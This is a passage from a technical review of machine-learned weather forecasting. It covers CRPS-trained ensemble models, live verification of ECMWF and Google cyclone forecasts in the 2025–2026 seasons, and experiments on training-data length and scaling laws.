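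Price and colleagues measured how much the forecasts would help someone decide whether to prepare for extreme weather. If preparing costs 1 and being hit unprepared costs 20, preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds 5%. The team varied this ratio and compared the money saved with what a perfect forecast would save. For temperatures and winds in the top 0.01% for the place and season, GenCast was more valuable than ENS at one, five and seven days, wherever either forecast was better than climatology.

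GenCast's average tropical cyclone track was about as accurate as an ENS track made 12 hours later, for lead times of one to four days. The team also estimated the power output of 5,344 wind farms, summed over groups of farms within regions 120 to 480 km across. This tests whether the ensemble members produce realistic maps, because a region's total output varies more when its farms are windy or calm together. GenCast's CRPS was about 20% better than ENS's up to two days ahead and 10 to 20% better from two to four days. The estimates used an idealised power formula and winds at 10 metres, although most turbines stand closer to 100 metres high.

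A 15-day GenCast forecast takes about 8 minutes on one Google TPU v5 chip, and separate chips can produce the ensemble members at the same time. This is slow for a learned model because each forecast needs 1,170 runs of the network.

### Training on CRPS itself

ECMWF took a more direct route with the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), its own learned model, which it had first trained on squared error. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of the design and feeds random noise into the network's layers, so each run gives a different forecast. During training, two or four copies of the network start from the same ERA5 state, and the loss is the CRPS of their forecasts against the state that followed. Each 6-hour step takes one run of the network.

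Lang and colleagues could not use the fair CRPS unchanged. If one member of a pair matches the outcome perfectly, the fair score is 0 wherever the other member is, so training does not constrain the other member. They fixed this by mixing in 5% of the traditional score, and called the result the "almost fair" CRPS.

The team trained the model on ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 and adapted it to ECMWF's operational analyses for 2016 to 2023. In tests on February to September 2024, the model and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble started from the same states, and the team scored both against the same analyses and against observations from weather balloons and ground stations. The learned model was 5 to 20% better for most quantities above the surface.

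GenCast could do worse from about 16 km up, at pressures of 100 hectopascals and below. Its loss gives these heights little weight, and GraphCast, whose loss did the same, had the same weakness. A coarser version of AIFS-CRPS, whose weights never fell below a fifth of the weight near the ground, lost less skill there, and Lang and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the weighting. The archive covered the stratosphere equally well for both versions of AIFS-CRPS, so this is fairly direct evidence that a model's skill depends on the score it is trained on.

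The new loss also stopped the blurring. AIFS trained on squared error lost fine detail as the forecast went on, while members of AIFS-CRPS kept it for the full 15 days. But early versions of AIFS-CRPS had the opposite fault: small wiggles built up in maps that should be smooth. The team fixed this by changing the network so that it adds its predicted change to a copy of the current state smoothed to about 300 km, instead of to the full state, so old small-scale errors cannot pile up.

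ECMWF has since put the model into daily operation. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, report that it was more accurate than diffusion-based models in tests. Training on CRPS also makes rollouts practical, because each step needs only one run of the network.

Google DeepMind switched to CRPS as well. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents FGN, which uses a network much like GenCast's. For each ensemble member and time step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into every layer. Its training loss is the fair CRPS of two members. In tests on 2023, FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. At lead times of 3 to 5.5 days, its average cyclone tracks were about as accurate as GenCast's made a day later. FGN produces a 15-day forecast in just under a minute, eight times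 faster than GenCast.

FGN's maps are realistic even though its loss scores each place separately and would not penalize the separate coin tosses in the two-town example. Alet and colleagues suggest this is because the 32 numbers are the only source of randomness for 87 million output values. The model therefore cannot vary every place independently, and the easiest way to get them all right may be to learn how they vary together. The constraint has side effects, such as faint honeycomb patterns in some humidity maps. One of the networks also produced unstable forecasts, and the team had to replace it.

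### How much credit the score deserves

As a control, GenCast's developers trained the same kind of network to predict the next state directly, using squared error, and made an ensemble by adding noise to its starting states. GenCast had a better CRPS than this control, called GenCast-Perturbed, on 99% of targets, and GenCast-Perturbed was badly overconfident. The two models shared a network design and a 12-hour step, so most of this gap must come from the change in training task and the way each model creates its ensemble members.

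GenCast-Perturbed was still better than ENS, or competitive with it, on 82% of targets. An earlier ensemble, which the team made by perturbing GraphCast, beat ENS on only 27%. The two percentages use slightly different standards, but the gap is large. Both models learned from ERA5 with squared error, but the newer one had a different network, took longer time steps and wasn't trained on rollouts. These changes probably account for much of the progress between GraphCast and GenCast. However, training on rollouts had made GraphCast's blurring worse, so dropping it was partly a change of score.

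GenCast-Perturbed was still weak at predicting the details that training on squared error smooths away. Price and colleagues scored forecasts of the average and highest values within regions of various sizes. GenCast-Perturbed matched or beat ENS on 86% of targets for the averages but only 50% for the highest values, while GenCast beat ENS on about 98% for both. Changing the training task therefore helped most with the highest values, which are what people need warnings about.

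For FGN, Alet and colleagues separated some of the causes by training smaller versions and comparing each with GenCast.

| Version of FGN | Targets on which it beat GenCast | Average gain in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size and 12-hour steps, one network, no rollouts | more than 90% | 2.7% |
| The same, with rollouts of up to 8 steps | 99% | 4% |
| Full model: larger, 6-hour steps, four networks | 99.9% | 6.5% |

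Replacing diffusion with CRPS and shared noise gave less than half of the full gain. Rollouts added about half as much as that change did, and the rest came from a larger model, shorter steps and averaging over four networks. With these additions, the four networks took about 1,960 chip-days to train, compared with about 160 for the original GenCast, although the chips were not identical. But more computing does not explain GenCast's own advance, because it trained for about five days on 32 chips, while GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 older ones.

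In *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation*, Jacq, Couairon and colleagues (2026) started with a 1-degree GenCast, which runs its network 59 times per step, and trained copies that need only 8 runs. The best copy improved on the original's CRPS by 0.8% on average. They then trained it further, using CRPS as a reward for forecasts it had generated itself. The improvement rose to 1.5%, and the copy beat the original on 93% of targets. The data were the same ERA5 record. The gain from the reward is small, and some of it may come from the extra training.

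One objection to training on the test score is that the model may have learned only to do well on the test. Jacq and colleagues reply that they rewarded only 12-hour forecasts, yet the gain over the original model grew with lead time, up to a week ahead. This makes a narrow trick unlikely, but it does not show that the maps became more realistic, because CRPS does not measure their realism at any lead time.

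*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces CRPS to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler, and meteorologists were already using proper scores in the 1970s. For decades, physics-based ensembles could be judged by CRPS, but they did not suddenly improve. Their developers could use the score to compare finished systems and adjust settings, whereas training a neural network can adjust millions of weights directly to improve it.

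More training on a good score does not remove the archive's limits, either. Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, used CRPS to train networks that forecast 12 hours, one day, three days or five days ahead in a single step. With more training, the 12-hour and one-day forecasts for held-back dates generally kept improving. The three-day and five-day forecasts improved at first and then got worse, while the score on the training dates went on improving, because the networks had begun to memorise the archive. A network needs more examples to learn a wider range of possible outcomes, and ERA5 provides only one outcome per date.

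Park and colleagues improved forecasts by adding easier training tasks built from the same dates. They sometimes gave the network a noisy copy of the answer, as in GenCast's training, and had it forecast the full range of outcomes from there. With an FGN-style network, this reduced the error by 9% at three days and 7% at five, but by less than 1% at 12 hours. The gains were largest where the archive had the least data for the forecasting task.

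These results favour the version of the checking explanation in which progress depends on what Wei describes as how closely the score matches a forecast's real quality. CRPS improves on RMSE in that respect, but it is no faster or more objective and takes no less compute, so quicker checking cannot explain the gains. A supporter of the data explanation can answer that GenCast-Perturbed, trained on squared error, had already come close to ENS on most targets. On that reading, ERA5 supplied most of the forecasting skill, and the new objectives turned it into forecasts with well-calibrated probabilities and realistic storms.

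## Forecasts checked in real time: ECMWF's operations and hurricane seasons

Most of the tests described so far used past weather, so developers could score a year of forecasts within hours. A live forecast can be scored only after the weather it predicts has happened. ECMWF and the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) have used learned models in daily forecasting since 2025, which allows a comparison between live checking and the earlier hindcasts.

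### How long a live comparison takes

One live forecast settles little, because the gap between two models' errors changes from day to day. Suppose one model's errors are on average d% smaller than another's, and the daily gap typically strays from that average by s%. The average over n independent forecasts then has a standard error of s/√n. For the lead to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, the comparison needs

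n = (2s / d)²

independent forecasts. A lead of 5% with a daily variation of 15% requires 36.

Forecasts on successive days are correlated, which lengthens the wait. If each day's gap has a correlation φ with the previous day's, n daily forecasts carry about as much information as n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent ones. With φ = 0.6, that is a quarter of n, so getting the equivalent of 36 independent ten-day forecasts takes 144 days. The last outcome arrives ten days later, about five months after the start. A lead of 2% would take two and a half years. These values are invented, but correlation can have an even larger effect in practice, as it did for some targets in GraphCast's 2018 test.

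Forecasts of rare events take longer to check. Forecasts for the same hurricane tend to share the same mistakes, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts. Suppose a model beats its rival on a share p of storms. After n storms, the standard error of that share is about 0.5/√n, so a result two standard errors above one half requires n = 1/(p − 0.5)². Establishing a lead takes about 11 storms if the model wins on 80% of them, and 100 if it wins on 60%. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025 and 10 in 2026, so the weaker lead would take eight to ten seasons to establish. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), only one of the 2026 storms became a hurricane, against an average of seven, so that Atlantic season provides very little evidence about forecasts of strong storms.

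The Indian monsoon reaches each place only once a year. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of the date when steady rain begins, which farmers use to decide when to plant. Many learned models train on data up to about 2018, which left six monsoons, 2019 to 2024, for a clean test. The team added 14 more by running hindcasts for 1965 to 1978, before the usual training years begin. Collecting that many from live forecasts would take until 2038, but the starting states for the earlier years are less accurate.

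### ECMWF's learned models in service

ECMWF began running its learned model, AIFS, four times a day as a public test in October 2023 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). The single-forecast version, AIFS Single, went into operation on 25 February 2025. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which is trained on a form of CRPS and makes 51 forecasts at a time, followed on 1 July 2025. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced both with version 2 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora, another learned model.

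Operational status means ECMWF supports the model around the clock. AIFS runs alongside the physics-based IFS and starts from the same analysis, which draws on about 60 million observations (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF (2025) reported that the learned ensemble runs more than ten times as fast as the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

*Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that AIFS was more accurate than the IFS for most quantities, both near the ground and higher up, with errors typically 5 to 15% smaller in the medium range. Its rainfall forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. As a rule of thumb, physics-based models gain a day of lead time per decade, so the same improvement would take them five to ten years. AIFS also made fewer large errors in temperature near the ground, especially in still winter weather.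 The IFS was a stronger baseline than before, because an upgrade in November 2024 had brought its largest gain in ensemble scores above the surface from any single upgrade since 2011.

The IFS still forecast the strength of tropical cyclones better than AIFS, which made them too weak. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* also calls the physics-based system indispensable for processes that link the atmosphere to other parts of the Earth system and for fine detail, because its grid spacing is 9 km, compared with 31 km for AIFS.

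In October 2025 ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several other learned models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. The weather may have been harder to predict, or the loss may have come from ECMWF's repeated changes to the analyses from which AIFS starts. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes an extreme case. When they started version 1 from the analyses of the next IFS upgrade, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF therefore had to upgrade both systems on the same day.

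To prepare version 2, the team trained it further on current analyses and on experimental analyses from the new system for mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. This removed the loss of skill, except for a small one in Arctic temperatures, which Clare and colleagues attribute to a shortage of winter examples. They could score Arctic forecasts as easily as any others, so a lack of data, rather than of checks, probably held the model back there. They had also used experimental analyses to find the original loss of skill before the upgrade, so users didn't have to discover it in live forecasts.

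Clare and colleagues write that some gains in realism in version 2 did not translate directly into better scores, so they also need separate diagnostics to guide development. Version 1, for example, produced poorly formed tropical circulation cells, with vertical winds too strong at the top of the atmosphere. In version 2, the cells form properly and have realistic strength.

### Which record counts as the truth

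A live forecast still needs a record of what happened, and different records can give different rankings. The measured error depends on the forecast's real error f, the record's own error t, and the correlation r between the two:

measured error = √(f² + t² − 2rft)

Suppose a physics-based model has a true error of 1 degree and a learned model has a true error of 0.9. If both are scored against an analysis whose own error is 0.4 degrees and unrelated to theirs, the learned model scores better, with a measured error of 0.98 degrees against 1.08. But an analysis takes its first guess from a physics-based model, so it may share that model's errors. If the correlation between the two sets of errors is 0.5, the physics-based model's measured error falls to 0.87 degrees, and it scores better than the learned model despite being less accurate.

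Scoring forecasts against another centre's analysis reduces the advantage a model has when it is scored against its own centre's, although the two centres use many of the same observations. Weather stations and balloons provide a more independent check, but they measure single points while models forecast for whole grid cells, and this mismatch makes a better model's lead look smaller. For example, if an older model has an error of 1.0 degrees, a learned model has an error of 0.9 degrees, and the mismatch adds an independent error of 1 degree, the measured errors are 1.41 and 1.35 degrees. The learned model's lead then shrinks from 10% to about 5%.

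Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, scored seven learned models over India in 2022 against several records. All but Aurora had their lowest errors against ERA5, on which they had mainly trained. Aurora, which trained on sixteen datasets, came closest to ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. GraphCast, whose operational version trained further on ECMWF's high-resolution data, was closest to ERA5 for the first day and to the high-resolution record after that. A good score may therefore partly reflect a model's resemblance to its training data.

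The models' errors were 15 to 45% larger against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that tests against reanalysis can overstate skill. Even an excellent forecast would show some of this gap, because of the mismatch between station and grid cell. By the formula above, a mismatch uncorrelated with the forecast error and about 0.6 to 1.05 times its size would be enough to produce the gap. A fixed mismatch should matter less as forecast errors grow, but the gap widened to about a factor of two at 15 days. The models may therefore also share some of ERA5's faults. For example, their rainfall closely resembled ERA5's, but compared with rain gauges it included too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain.

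Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, scored ECMWF's two operational ensembles on wind speed 10 metres above the ground at 9,246 stations. In tests from 13 September to 30 November 2025, the physics-based ensemble also unexpectedly beat the machine-learning one, AIFS ENS, at every lead time from 1 to 15 days, with a CRPS about 4% better. Both ensembles did worse than a simple forecast made from each station's 50 most recent observations.

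Raw forecasts do badly at stations partly because they describe a grid cell, so they may miss the effect of a sheltering hill. Their ensembles also had too little spread. Weather services correct such faults by statistical post-processing. One of the methods that Kocsis and Baran used assumes that wind speed follows a bell curve cut off at zero, with

centre = a + b² × ensemble average

variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance

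For each station and lead time, the method chooses the values of a, b, c and d that give the best CRPS over the previous 60 days. At a sheltered station with a = −1 and b² = 0.7, an ensemble average of 8 metres per second becomes a forecast centred on 4.6 metres per second.

After this correction, the physics-based ensemble kept a significant lead only for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12, AIFS ENS was slightly ahead, but not significantly. The correction cannot add new information about next week's weather, so most of the physics-based system's lead before correction probably came from local detail and better spread, which four numbers per station could largely supply.

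These results seem to conflict with ECMWF's evaluation, in which AIFS led for wind near the ground, especially over Europe and in flatter terrain. They also differ from the AIFS-CRPS developers' station tests, in which the learned model did better in the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes. Kocsis and Baran point out that those tests covered a different, longer period and different stations. Their own test covered only 79 days. ECMWF replaced both systems in May 2026, so the comparison describes older versions.

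Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, warn that most evaluations of learned models cover at most a few years, which is short for many atmospheric processes. They want standard benchmarks to include real observations as well as analyses, but acknowledge that users need meteorological expertise to interpret them.

### Google's cyclone model in the 2025 and 2026 seasons

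Google DeepMind's cyclone model, WeatherNext Cyclones, uses the same kind of network as FGN. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of nearly 5,000 past storms, whose positions and strengths experts had estimated. The NHC first used AI weather models in live operations in 2025.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the official forecasts that the NHC issues every six hours. After each storm, specialists reconstruct its path and strength from all the evidence, and the forecasts are judged against this "best track". The report on the 2025 season used best tracks as they stood on 11 February 2026 and appeared on 30 March, four months after the season ended.

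The NHC scores the version of each model's forecast that forecasters could have used at the time. If the newest run is not ready, the NHC uses one that is 6 or 12 hours old and shifts it to match the storm's current position. A live score therefore reflects any accuracy lost to late delivery, which a hindcast can easily leave out. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual centres of storms in 2025.

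| Basin and lead time | Forecasts | Official forecast (km) | Google (km) | ECMWF, physics-based (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 58 | 49 | 70 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 151 | 123 | 190 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 312 | 321 | 323 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

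Google's three-day forecasts in the Atlantic had an average error 18% smaller than the official forecasts, and its five-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific had an average error 22% smaller. The five-day figures rest on little evidence, because a storm must last at least five days to supply one such forecast, and 59 forecasts at six-hour intervals amount to only about 15 days of starting times.

The developers report that their model gains a day or more of lead time over other leading models. The live record partly supports this. In the Atlantic, Google's three-day error (123 km) was about the same as the two-day error of ECMWF's physics-based model (121 km), but the advantage had disappeared by five days. The comparison also somewhat favours Google, because its entry is an ensemble average, while ECMWF's is a single forecast.

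A storm's strength is harder to forecast. The next table gives the average error in forecasts of maximum sustained wind, in knots (one knot is about half a metre per second). The baseline uses only a storm's recent behaviour and past statistics, so a model that does no better has no skill.

| Basin and lead time | Official forecast | Google | US regional hurricane model | ECMWF, physics-based | Baseline |
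|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 35.3 | 37.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 10.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 14.2 | 16.7 | 12.0 | 26.0 | 24.3 |

Google's model was about as good as the official forecast in the Atlantic and somewhat worse in the eastern Pacific. There, the regional physics-based model, which uses a much finer grid, was well ahead at five days. For storms that strengthened very rapidly, the official forecasts in both basins had a better record from 2023 to 2025 than the models available in real time.

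Google DeepMind reports three-day errors for its model of about 100 km in position and 11 knots in strength for 2023 to 2025. In the NHC's data, the model's 2025 errors averaged about 105 km and 14 knots across both basins. Google DeepMind's figures cover storms worldwide, and the strength of Atlantic storms was unusually hard to forecast in 2025, with baseline errors up to 90% above the five-year average.

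The NHC's comparison is not fully independent, because Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored Google's cyclone paper. But the forecast errors are calculated from recorded forecasts by simple arithmetic, which leaves little room for bias. The official forecast is not independent of Google's model either, since NHC forecasters used the model as guidance during the season.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that ECMWF's AIFS forecast the tracks of the 2025 hurricanes better than ECMWF's physics-based model but showed no skill for their strength. AIFS and Google's model use grids of similar spacing, so resolution cannot explain why Google's model predicts strength better. The ensemble versions of both also train on forms of CRPS. Google's additional training on past storms is a likelier reason, because ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses underestimate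 the strength of cyclones, while the storm database records their estimated strength. Google DeepMind says that nobody fully understands how its model predicts strength so well on a coarse grid. Experiments that remove strong storms from training test the role of the data more directly.

Google's lead in track forecasting continued in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and another co-author of Google's paper. Up to 6 September, Google's five-day track errors across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. Google's model and the official forecast were equally accurate on storm strength, and a weighted combination of several models was the most accurate.

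Hurricane Isaias struck Florida in October 2026, and physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service had forecast a landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab that ranks Google's ensembles first, AI ensembles from ECMWF and the US weather service next, and the physics-based ones well behind. Three days ahead, Google's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is a co-author of Google's paper and previously led the introduction of AI models at the NHC. The AI forecasts of Isaias were a striking success, but it was the only Atlantic hurricane of the year.

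### What live checking changed

Much of the selection among AI models took place in hindcasts, before live forecasts began to count. ECMWF had tested AIFS's designs on past years. Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the NHC worked with partners to test AI tools thoroughly before using any for operational decisions. During the 2025 season, forecasters gained experience with the models and began to use them as guidance.

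The live season could have contradicted the hindcasts, because nobody can tune a model to weather that has not happened. Google's track errors were about the same in 2025 as in the hindcast years, so there is no sign that its earlier results came from tuning to those years. Masiwal and colleagues point out that hindcasts of extreme events can also mislead, because researchers often start them shortly before a known event. Such tests cannot measure how often a model predicts an event that never comes.

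Live use also revealed faults or made them more urgent. Six months after launching AIFS Single, ECMWF replaced it with version 1.1 to correct a problem with rainfall forecasts that had reached users. The 2025 hurricane season drew attention to AIFS's underestimates of cyclone strength, a fault that hindcasts had already shown in Pangu-Weather in 2022. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presented a remedy. Lowry reports that it cut the error in AIFS's cyclone strength to about a third in tests on 2025 storms. ECMWF could run those tests without waiting because the 2025 season was already over. The correction so far applies only to AIFS Single, and the ensemble forecasts that hurricane forecasters prefer still underestimate cyclone strength.

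Forecasters also learned how much the models' forecasts change from one run to the next, which neither RMSE nor CRPS measures. A track that moves back and forth every six hours is hard to use for planning an evacuation, even if its average error is low. Lowry describes how Google's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, jumped around at first, although their track errors were much lower than any competitor's. ECMWF's advisory committee, by contrast, found learned models less jumpy than physics-based ones.

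After the 2025 season, Google raised the number of forecasts in each ensemble from 50 to 1,000 to capture unlikely outcomes, such as the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in October 2025. The larger ensemble takes more computing to run but does not require retraining the model.

Melissa probably improved the model's reputation more than its design. Four days before landfall, the official forecast was 20 km off the storm's track, and NOAA rated Google's model the best individual model for Melissa's track. Google DeepMind says its model helped the NHC forecast the storm's strengthening and landfall. In the eastern Pacific that year, the official five-day track errors were 26% below the five-year average, although the storms were only about 1% easier to predict by the NHC's baseline. AI guidance may have contributed to the lower errors, but one season is not enough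 to separate its effect from that of other improvements.

India's agriculture ministry used AIFS and NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid of physics and machine learning, to send monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers in 2025. It had to choose the models before any live test, so it relied on hindcasts. Masiwal and colleagues had compared models' hindcasts with rainfall records and found that, up to 15 days ahead, most predicted the start of the rains about two days more accurately than historical average dates did. The 2025 monsoon reached southern India very early and then stalled for more than two weeks. Both models' forecasts from 20 May captured the early rains and the pause. This was a demanding test because the pause was so unusual, but it covered only one monsoon.

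## Training on fewer years, fewer storms or repeated data

The 2025 monsoon added one season to the record, and live forecasting can't add more than one a year. To test how much the record matters, researchers therefore change the training data. They leave out years or storms, train on the same dates more times, or add simulated weather, and then score the forecasts as before. Forecast skill should change markedly if abundant data drives progress, and only a little if easy checking does.

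### Old years and recent years

Lam and colleagues trained four versions of GraphCast on data from 1979 to the end of 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, and tested them on Z500 forecasts for 2021. The version trained to 2017 was still competitive with HRES, and training to the end of 2020 improved the scores further, although it added only 8% more data. Adding the years 1959 to 1978 had lengthened GraphCast's record by half but improved its forecasts little, so a recent year seems to help the model far more than an old one.

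Subich (2024), in *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, gives some reasons why this might be so. GraphCast receives no information about ocean temperature, sea ice, land use or greenhouse gases, so it may learn the effects of their present state from recent weather. Recent analyses are also more accurate, because with more and better observations ERA5 depends less on its physics model. However, training only on recent years may make the network forget patterns that occurred only in earlier decades.

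Subich, who works for Canada's weather service, wanted to adapt GraphCast to the Canadian analysis, which had existed in its current form only since July 2019. Subich fine-tuned the model, which means training a finished model further, on the two and a half years to December 2021. In tests on 2023, the adapted model beat both the unmodified GraphCast and the Canadian physics-based forecast. Either the new analysis or the recent dates could have caused the gain, so Subich repeated the procedure with ERA5 data for the same dates. Skill on 2023 also rose, so recent data helped even without a change of archive.

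Two and a half years of data, or only about 3,660 six-hourly states, were enough to update a network already trained on 39 years. The single-step stages of the fine-tuning went through these states about 25 times. All of the fine-tuning took 37 processor-days, compared with roughly two and a half processor-years to train the original GraphCast.

The effect of using newer training data is hard to separate from the effects of using better data or more of it. Couairon and colleagues, whom Subich cites, found a shift in ERA5 after 2000 and got better forecasts by training on later years, which they attributed to improvements in the observing network. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) describes a system that pulls an IFS forecast towards one from AIFS. When the developers fine-tuned AIFS on ECMWF's analyses for 2016 to 2023 instead of 2016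 to 2020, the combined system's skill improved by up to 10%, particularly in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether the improvement came from having more data or newer data.

Another ECMWF team removed old years instead. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's Data-Driven Forecasting System AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) added the surface ocean, waves and sea ice to AIFS. Their ocean record starts in 1993, so they could no longer train from 1979. To measure the effect of losing the earlier years, they compared a network pre-trained on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022 with one pre-trained on 1993 to 2022, which left out 14 of the 44 years. They then trained both further on 2016 to 2022. In forecasts of Z500 for the second half of 2023, the two networks were equally good in the Northern Hemisphere and differed slightly in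 the Southern Hemisphere.

Removing a third of the archive did not markedly reduce skill, which counts against a simple version of the data explanation, in which every year helps. But the removed years were the oldest and had the least accurate data, and both networks finished training on the same seven recent years, which Hahner and colleagues say strongly influence the final model. Z500 is also a smooth, large-scale quantity, so the comparison is a poor guide to rare events.

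These results can also be read as partial support for the checking explanation. Older ERA5 states are less reliable both as training examples and as the answers used to score forecasts, so a training forecast for 1965 has a noisier score than one for 2020. Replacing old years with new ones therefore improves both the data and the checking.

### A model with eight years of data

Smith, Pope and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning*, trained Nested-EAGLE, an experimental model from the US agency NOAA, on only eight years of analyses, from February 2015 to January 2023, without pre-training on ERA5. They had 11,616 examples, about a fifth of GraphCast's 56,980, and went through them about 82 times in the first stage of training. The data for most of the globe came from NOAA's global analysis. Over the contiguous United States, they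 used a finer regional analysis that draws on more local weather stations, and put it on a 6 km grid.

For comparison, the team trained a nearly identical network on the global analysis alone, using the same eight years, and scored both networks against measurements from stations, balloons and aircraft in the year after January 2024. Nested-EAGLE predicted wind and temperature near the ground in the United States three to four days ahead as accurately as the other network did one day ahead.

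The team then swapped the starting states. When Nested-EAGLE started from the global analysis alone, it began with that analysis's errors but returned to its usual accuracy for wind within one six-hour step. The comparison network, given the better starting state, lost the benefit almost at once. Nested-EAGLE's advantage therefore came from its training. The training loss differed slightly between the two networks, because the developers gave the United States a fixed 10% of Nested-EAGLE's loss, several times its share of the Earth's surface. Even so, the better regional data is the most likely source of a gain this large, and the number of training years had not changed.

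With eight years of training data, the two networks did not gain a similar lead higher in the atmosphere. They were about as accurate as NOAA's physics-based global forecast on Z500 and on winds at the height of the jet stream. Over Europe, they were modestly more accurate than NOAA's forecast on some quantities and tied with it on the rest. Models trained on about 40 years of ERA5 have clearly beaten ECMWF's physics-based system on Z500, and Smith and colleagues suggest that their own shorter training record explains the difference.

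The suggestion is plausible, but the datasets differ in more than the number of years they cover. NOAA upgraded its systems during those eight years, whereas a single unchanged system produced all of ERA5. The team had decided against pre-training on ERA5 because it saw no obvious sign that eight years were too few. It is now adding that step, which will test the suggestion directly. The Norwegian weather service's model, Bris, was pre-trained on ERA5 and then trained on only two and a half years of ECMWF and Norwegian data. It reached state-of-the-art skill up to two and a half days ahead.

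### How error falls as training grows

Researchers who study large language models have found that error falls in a regular way as training grows. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, looked for the same regularity in weather models and fitted a power law:

L(D) = α × D^(−β)

Here L is the loss on held-back weather, D is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants that researchers estimate for each model. Multiplying D by ten divides L by 10^β, whatever the starting point. With β = 0.5, for example, four times the data halves the loss. The law is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so researchers can extend it to predict the result of a larger run.

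Yu and colleagues trained versions of five models under the same conditions, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2020, and scored their six-hour forecasts for 2021. The loss is a squared error, so the last column of the table gives the equivalent reduction in RMSE.

| Model | β | Ten times the data divides the loss by | Equivalent cut in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 3.2 | 44% |
| AIFS | 0.46 | 2.9 | 41% |
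| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 2.7 | 39% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 2.3 | 34% |
| SFNO (NVIDIA) | 0.34 | 2.2 | 32% |

D counts the samples a network has processed, not the years in the archive, so these figures support the data explanation less than they appear to. A network that trains ten times as long on the same 42 years has ten times the D. The exponent β measures how quickly a network learns from ERA5, not how much it would gain if ERA5 were longer. If GraphCast's β of 0.36 applied to years of archive, adding the two decades of data that start in 1959 should have cut its loss by about 14%, but Lam and colleagues gained little from them.

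The experiments show that a larger network needs more training samples to be worthwhile. At the smaller of two training volumes, enlarging Pangu-Weather helped less than enlarging the other models. With twice the volume, it helped more. Yu and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computing, processing more samples helped more than enlarging the network.

Their networks stopped before they had seen the whole archive once. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, went further and passed over it several times. They used a plain transformer and an unweighted squared error, and trained on every hour of ERA5 from 1979 to 2016, about 333,000 states. They measured the budget for each run in arithmetic operations. At each budget they tried small networks with long training and large networks with short training.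 The small ones were too simple to use all the samples, and the large ones ran out of budget before they had learned enough, so the lowest loss lay in between. Across budgets, the best combinations followed two more power laws:

samples processed ∝ C^0.431

number of weights ∝ C^0.584

where C is the budget. Ten times the computing calls for about 2.7 times as many samples and 3.8 times as many weights.

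The laws fitted well over a thousandfold range of training compute. Near the top of that range, a network with 204 million weights trained for about six hours on 32 processors and matched the accuracy of GraphCast, which had trained for four weeks on 32 chips of a similar generation. For that amount of compute, the formula gives about three passes over the archive.

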